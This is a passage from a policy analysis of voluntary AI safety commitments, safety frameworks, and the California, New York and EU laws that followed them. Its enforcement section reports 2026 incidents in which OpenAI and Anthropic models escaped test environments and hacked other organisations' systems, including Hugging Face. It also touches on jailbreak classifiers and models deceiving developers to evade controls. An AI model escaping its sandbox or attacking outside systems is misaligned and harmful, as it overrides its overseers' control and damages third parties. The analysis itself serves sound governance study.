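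Having more staff to write things down does not seem to explain the higher scores, because Anthropic beat Apple, IBM and Nvidia by at least 26 points despite being far smaller than any of them. The number of people who write publicly about AI safety may matter more. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had published material about how they were meeting the commitments, namely the seven July signatories and one later signatory, Salesforce. Publishing this material did not guarantee a high score, since Inflection published some and still scored low.

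The commitments more likely described what the leading developers were already doing or planning to do. The Biden administration drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*. In May 2023, two months before the announcement, the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House. Those are the four companies with the highest scores. The September signatories accepted commitments that other companies had helped to shape. Both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues also suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

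The explanation most favourable to voluntary commitments is that the leaders influenced the other signatories to improve, though only weakly. If so, the others should have become more like the leaders over time. The study can't show whether this happened, because it scored each company only once. It also scored only signatories, leaving out companies such as xAI and Mistral, so it can't show whether the ten weaker signatories did any better than they would have without signing.

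The leaders' promises don't seem to explain the practices that the weaker signatories shared with them. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Most of the companies that make audio or image models belong to the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard attaches a record of origin to a file. Adobe and Microsoft helped found that coalition in 2021, two years before the first White House commitments.

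### What published documents can and can't show

The researchers scored only what companies published, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. A company may protect its weights very well and have sensible reasons to keep its methods secret, since the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company published enough to meet each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

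Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so it is the fairest one to judge on public documents. If a company released a model the commitment covered and published no report, it did not keep the commitment. Forum members earned 81 percent of the points for this commitment, and the other signatories earned 54 percent.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations, the least flattering kind of disclosure. All five are Forum members, so none of the ten weaker signatories followed the leaders in publishing these evaluations.

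A point can also overstate how well a company kept a commitment. Where a commitment was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company acted against the commitment elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

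A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on their bug bounties, which are payments for reports of flaws. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta all excluded jailbreaks and cases where a model helps with misuse. Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, because the wording was so loose that even a bounty with large gaps arguably complied. A yes-or-no indicator does not record such gaps, and all three companies got a point for including AI systems in their bounties.

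Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded all problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues later gave the company full marks for flaw reporting. OpenAI may have widened the programme in the months between, or the researchers may have judged it more generously.

The same article relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still scored full marks for red-teaming. This was possible because the indicators measure whether a company tests its models and which dangers it covers, but not whether it gives testers enough time or would delay a launch over their findings.

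Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, though the first commitment names this danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a step towards self-replication. In the study's scoring, only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every danger on the White House's list, which matches Stein-Perlman's criticism.

Companies have also disputed what counts as keeping a commitment. Meta says it fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure, though Meta got that point in another way. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence for the fourth commitment, but received no credit because it didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems. No official body checks compliance, so nobody has the authority to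 settle such disputes.

### Did the companies do anything because they had promised to?

The study is weak evidence that the commitments changed anything, partly because companies could earn points for things they had done before signing. The researchers supplemented their own reading with an automated search for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did.

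*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* commented in 2023 that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. A year later Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked all seven July signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found more red-teaming and watermarking, and some investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and rewarding reports of flaws. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the Benton Institute's summary of her article, said it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed. That November, companies were still saying that they were working to fulfil them (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*).

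Two changes are more likely to have resulted from the commitments. The second commitment called for a forum, and the Frontier Model Forum appeared within days. Its founders must have planned it earlier, but perhaps with the commitments in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, which must be a newer practice because the institute didn't exist when the companies made the commitments. But no other signatory got the point for sharing information with government, so the practice had spread no further by the end of 2024.

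Companies were supposed to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. When the Trump administration took office in January 2025, it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. In early March, Anthropic removed them from its website without apparent notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which credits the watchdog group The Midas Project with spotting the change. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported.

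The fuller version of the study had singled out Anthropic's web page on its commitments as an example for other companies, because it matched each promise to what the company had done. The page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, now links the company's practices to the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and several other pledges, but not to any of the eight promises of 2023. Anthropic may well be keeping those promises anyway, since the pledges overlap a great deal. That overlap also makes it very hard to tell whether the 2023 commitments still have any influence of their own.

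Nobody seems to have scored all 16 companies again since the end of 2024. A second round using the same 30 indicators would show whether the weaker signatories had moved closer to the leaders, and whether the leaders' scores had fallen after the administration that asked for the commitments left office.

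## Safety frameworks: how one company's policy became common practice

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice spreading among AI developers. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic says both appeared within a few months of its own policy, though Google DeepMind's came eight months later.

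When METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the main policies in August 2024, it covered only those three companies. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed nine more: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, though xAI's framework was still a draft. The deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted, February 10, 2025, fell between the two counts. The December version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still lists the same twelve companies.

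### Who published and who didn't

All twelve are Seoul signatories. Ten were among the original sixteen. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four companies that joined later, along with China's 01.AI and MiniMax.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed. It found that ten had missed at least one part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which both appear on METR's list. Its test was therefore stricter than counting documents. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

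According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no qualifying safety framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

Z.ai and Mistral matter most here because both still release widely used models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that neither had published a framework by early June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has meanwhile joined nine other AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to some independent testing and to early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international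 declaration on AI safety and security*. It has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to regulators, so it may have an unpublished one.

In the same index, Z.ai and Mistral, which both signed at Seoul, got a D- and an F for their safety frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, also got a D- and an F. Four companies are too few to prove much, but signing doesn't seem to have made any difference to Z.ai or Mistral.

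The wording of the Seoul promises has spread further than the frameworks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, but a set of industry commitments in China uses similar language about testing for severe threats and being open about what models can do, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### How a test result leads to a safeguard

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer first describes how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

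Staff then test new models against the threshold. They must try to draw out everything a model can do, because a patient attacker may find abilities that a careless test misses. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must put the matching safeguards in place before release. Anthropic says that when test results were ambiguous, it acted as if the model had reached the threshold and added the safeguards.

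Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, which applies to this threshold, sets requirements for security and deployment. For security, the company must protect the model's weights against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists and its own employees, but not against a state that targets it with novel methods. For deployment, it must map the ways someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and have testers attack them. The testers must show that a realistic attacker is highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The company must also be able to fix a newly discovered jailbreak quickly.

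Other developers apply the same logic through different procedures. OpenAI has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Google DeepMind staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

xAI uses a number. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. This is easy to check, at least for xAI, but it isn't very strict. If a model answered 5 percent of such questions at random, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals aren't random, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

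### What the companies copied

METR's comparison breaks the frameworks into nine elements. The last column of this table follows from its lists.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
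| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements that every company adopted are mostly the least restrictive ones, such as a promise to update the policy. Several companies left out thresholds and conditions for halting, which are more demanding, even though the UK and Republic of Korea governments had written both into the Seoul text.

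The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the White House scoring took place also have more complete safety frameworks, with an average of 8.8 of the nine elements, compared with 6 for the other six companies. Of those other six, only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has all nine. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote G42's framework. Outside experts can apparently help a latecomer match the leaders' format quite quickly.

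Some details in the companies' safety policies appear to be borrowed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and G42 all define a biological threshold in terms of help for non-experts. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic's policy uses nearly the same phrase. The two companies are unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently, although both may have taken it from the same adviser.

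The other companies changed parts of Anthropic's policy when they wrote their own. At least seven of them set a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's 2025 version only listed cyber operations as something to investigate. Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that manipulate people.

Small differences in how companies word their risk thresholds can also matter a great deal. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a would-be attacker compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with having no generative AI, so both baselines stay fixed. Amazon compares its model with other public research and existing tools, and Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If rivals release equally dangerous models, Amazon's or Meta's model adds less risk, so it could stay under the threshold however dangerous it is.

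The most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Those totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Comparing AI companies with their peers is fairer. A company that copied the best-scoring practice among its peers on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies therefore haven't adopted good practices that already exist in the industry.

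| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which is surprising because a company can copy governance practices from banks or airlines without solving any research problem. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail something like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. This is more likely because companies are reluctant to give anyone the power to overrule their executives than because they don't know about these practices.

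Much of the remaining text is vague. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. The Seoul text required thresholds clear enough for someone to assess whether they had been breached, so a company can publish a framework on time and still not deliver what it promised.

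These scores warrant caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and because the researchers work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks they scored. However, they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 judgments, so others can check them.

### Did Anthropic cause the others to follow?

Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, but the idea probably didn't come from Anthropic alone. METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that it had been consulting with several parties about responsible scaling policies. Its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out on September 26, a week after Anthropic's policy, and used the same name for the idea. METR has an interest in claiming credit, but the shared name and the timing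 make it very likely that the two had been in contact. According to its *Published company policies*, METR has since written example frameworks and offers to help developers with theirs, so some of the similarity between companies may come from a common adviser.

The British government's request for safety policies in September 2023 is another possible cause. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* lists the seven recipients: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* shows that Anthropic had answered by October 5.

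That list suggests that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks because they had publicly promised to do so by a set date. Anthropic's example and a government request had not been enough. The three companies could read Anthropic's policy as easily as OpenAI and DeepMind could, and they received the same request from the British government. All three described their safety practices to the government that autumn, but none published a framework until shortly before the Seoul deadline, more than a year later.

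Anthropic's claim is strongest for OpenAI. In late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published, OpenAI announced that it was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", and it released the Preparedness Framework in December, though no deadline forced it to. But OpenAI was answering the British request at the time, and it may have started work before Anthropic's policy came out. Google DeepMind's framework is weaker evidence because it appeared days before Google signed the Seoul commitments, when the company must have known what they would contain.

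For the other nine companies, the deadline explains the timing much better than imitation does. If companies were adopting frameworks mainly because rivals had them, some that never signed at Seoul should have published one too, but METR's list has none. This isn't conclusive, because signing was easy for companies that already planned to publish a framework, so some of the nine might have published one without the promise. Eight of the twenty signatories did not publish one despite promising to.

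Anthropic may still have had a large indirect effect through the Seoul text. The text's thresholds, matching safeguards and promise to stop if the safeguards fell short were the main parts of the policy that METR had proposed and Anthropic had adopted eight months earlier. Governments got sixteen companies, including most of the industry's leaders, to promise the same, which would have been much harder if no company had tried it.

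Later revisions can't tell us much about voluntary influence, because California and the EU have since created legal duties around frameworks.

### Filters against biological weapons

A specific safeguard is a better test of influence than a policy document, because a developer has to build it and pay for it. Anthropic's main defence against its models helping with biological weapons is a pair of classifiers, separate AI models that screen what the user writes and what the main model produces. If either classifier detects dangerous content, the system blocks the exchange, so a jailbreak has to get past the classifiers as well as the main model.

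Anthropic's researchers published their method for blocking jailbreaks with classifiers at the end of January 2025. In their tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent, but running the model took about 24 percent more computing power. The company switched on its Level 3 safeguards, including classifiers, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It says other companies have since deployed similar classifiers, but it has not named them.

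The dates make it less clear that other developers were following Anthropic. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on April 16, 2025, with a reasoning monitor that blocks requests involving biological or chemical danger. The release came a month before Anthropic's safeguards went live, but two and a half months after Anthropic published its method. In July, OpenAI for the first time treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached its "High" biological threshold, and added stronger monitoring. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had come close enough to the company's threshold to warrant extra precautions. That month, xAI described filters on questions about biological and chemical weapons.

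Within about four months, four developers had announced stronger protection against much the same danger. Imitation could explain this, since Anthropic had shown publicly that the filters worked and what their drawbacks were. But the companies' models were also becoming capable of giving dangerous help at about the same time, and the companies had committed in their frameworks to respond when that happened. Filtering was a fairly obvious response, as companies had used classifiers to moderate online content for years. OpenAI's reasoning monitor also seems to differ somewhat in design from Anthropic's filters.

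The frameworks themselves probably had more influence than Anthropic's specific example. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its own policy. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted for the same reason, the spread of frameworks changed what companies built, even if no company copied another's classifiers.

METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

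### Late and missing safety reports

The Seoul signatories also agreed to a shortened version of all eight White House commitments, including public reporting of what their models can and can't do. Companies usually do this in a model card or system card, a document published with a new model that describes its abilities and safety testing. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published one.

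In the months after the Seoul deadline, three signatories released important models without one:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published the model card about three weeks later. It said that the first version was an experimental release and that the card would come when the model was generally available.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card. It said that the model was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate one.
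- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card on August 20. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not released the results.

OpenAI's reply is the most defensible, since the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and OpenAI had more capable ones at the time. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as frontier. Google's reply is weaker, since people could misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. However, the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting after a release, so Google could be late by any reasonable standard without clearly breaking its promise. The reply on xAI's behalf may well be true, but for six weeks the public had no way to check it.

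All three companies had published a framework by then, if we count xAI's draft. They were quicker to publish one than to show, at each release, that they had followed it.

xAI remains the clearest case of this. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that its evaluations included no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. Without that connection, a framework has the "if" but not the "then".

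Even the leading developers have not fully implemented their own frameworks. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, though Anthropic's listing is based on the company's own survey answer. It lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress, two and a half years after OpenAI published its first version.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report and publish their criticism. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it said none of its current models required such a review, though it was already running trials. Meta's revised framework also commits it to publishing "preparedness reports" and a description of how it intends its models to behave. By June 2026,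 it had not published that description.

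## How voluntary frameworks entered law in California, New York and the EU

Before 2025, a company could usually ignore or rewrite its own safety framework without breaking any law, as long as it didn't deceive its customers. California, New York and the European Union have since turned much of what the frameworks contain into legal duties for the largest developers.

Lawmakers in California and New York started from existing industry practice. In the opening findings of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, the legislature declared that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature used almost the same words in the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act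 to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The table compares the main terms. The EU penalties come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, by default |
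| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

### What California requires

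California law calls a company a "frontier developer" if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about a month to perform that many operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

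Large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, several of which come directly from the voluntary frameworks, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and security for model weights. The list also covers models a company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of these internal risks.

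For each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card satisfies this duty, so companies that already published thorough ones had little to change. But the developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, whereas the Seoul commitments set no deadline.

SB 53 would have affected the three late or missing safety reports of 2025. xAI's six-week delay in reporting on Grok 4 would now break the law if the model passed the compute threshold. OpenAI could no longer skip a report on a model like GPT-4.1 just by deciding that it wasn't a frontier model, because the law defines frontier models by the number of operations used to train them. Google might still be able to defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the first version was experimental, because the law doesn't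 treat giving others access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

### What California leaves to the companies

SB 53 has much less effect on what a framework contains. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes. A company must explain how it sets its capability thresholds and how it uses outside testers, but it can set the thresholds wherever it likes and doesn't have to hire any testers.

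SB 53's most important omission is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky. The law only requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Most of the voluntary frameworks set conditions for halting, so on this point the law requires less than those companies had already written down.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, so the company has to keep any promise it includes there. This gives the law some force beyond disclosure, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a promise to "consider" a pause is hard to break. A company can also drop a demanding commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That is still an improvement on voluntary practice, because the company can't remove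 an important part of its framework without disclosing and explaining the change.

The fines are very small relative to what the leading companies earn. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $1 million every five minutes. Even if a company committed several violations at once, the bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fines.

### How New York came to copy California

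New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

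The amendments replaced much of the original RAISE Act with California's text. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed protections for whistleblowers, including contractors, though California's law does protect employees who work on these risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version applied to models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version uses California's definitions.

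New York kept some stricter terms. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs.

This office could eventually limit how much the law leaves to companies, because it can write rules without new legislation. The text specifically mentions further reporting and publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office. It doesn't mention minimum safety standards, and a company would probably challenge any attempt to impose them.

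### The EU's optional code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Companies can choose how to show that they meet these duties, but the duties still apply if a developer releases a model's weights, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

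The voluntary part of the EU's rules is a code that independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code and follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

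The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to find another way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the safety chapter.

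Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike a company that rejects a purely voluntary commitment, Meta still has the same legal duties as Google or OpenAI. It gave up only the simplest way to prove that it meets them.

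The EU therefore requires providers to do more than publish a framework and follow it. They must also reduce the risks, and the Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and order changes. Regulators can also tell a company that it has set a threshold too high. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion.

However, the public may learn less from the EU's rules than from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that companies make their EU disclosures to regulators but must publish their California reports on their websites. If Mistral has written a framework, for example, only regulators can read it.

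### What enforcement has shown so far

The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

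Signing the code has not spared companies scrutiny. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, after their models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, which would exclude these incidents. A Commission official replied that the law doesn't apply during testing, but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That interpretation could well be challenged in court.

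The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has so far only sent requests for information. Until it orders a company to change something or fines one, we won't know how strictly it will judge a framework's contents.

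It also has few people to judge them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In June the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Political pressure may also discourage fines. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

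On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit apparently wasn't brought under SB 53, since neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions the law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found.

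SB 53 may have been hard to use here. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model's break-in to another company's computers may therefore not count if nobody is hurt. Earlier drafts were broader, but in response to opposition, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

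### Which developers the thresholds leave out

California's legislature deliberately put fewer requirements on smaller companies behind the frontier. A company with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but revenue below $500 million doesn't have to have a framework or publish risk assessments. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law does little to enforce even these duties, because the civil penalties for breaking them apply only to large frontier developers. New York's law has the same gap.

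A company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has none of these duties, however dangerous its models are. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to this in a joint letter about SB 53. They argued that the law should target risky models rather than large companies, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. These business groups also wanted to soften the bill in other ways, so they had reasons beyond safety to criticise it. But the expert group the governor had convened made the same point about DeepSeek, and the legislature accepted in its findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future.

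The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so whether a lab passes depends partly on who owns it. A lab inside a conglomerate such as Alibaba passes easily, while an independent lab with an equally capable model may not.

Neither state exempts foreign companies, and New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. But it would be much harder to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Although the EU faces the same difficulty, its rules cover more developers because they set a compute threshold ten times lower and have no revenue test. The Commission can also consider other signs of a model's importance, such as how many businesses use it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to EUbusiness.

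Compute thresholds also go out of date, because more efficient training will let companies build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered.

### Did voluntary promises help or hinder the laws?

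Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 suggests that voluntary practice helped the bill. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic had little to lose by supporting the bill, since the law would require its rivals to do what it already did. But lawmakers could see for themselves that several companies had published frameworks and stayed competitive.

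The history of California's previous bill, SB 1047, supports this argument only in part. The legislature passed it in 2024, when only three companies had published frameworks. The bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, with about a dozen frameworks published, he signed SB 53.

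The spread of voluntary frameworks may explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, but SB 53 was also far weaker. He objected to SB 1047 mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. SB 53 focuses on the largest models too, so he probably signed it more because its duties were lighter than because frameworks had spread. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before most companies had published frameworks, so the frameworks can't explain why that law exists.

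The opposite view is that voluntary promises weakened the laws. SB 53 certainly became weaker on its way through the legislature. The committee's analysis lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
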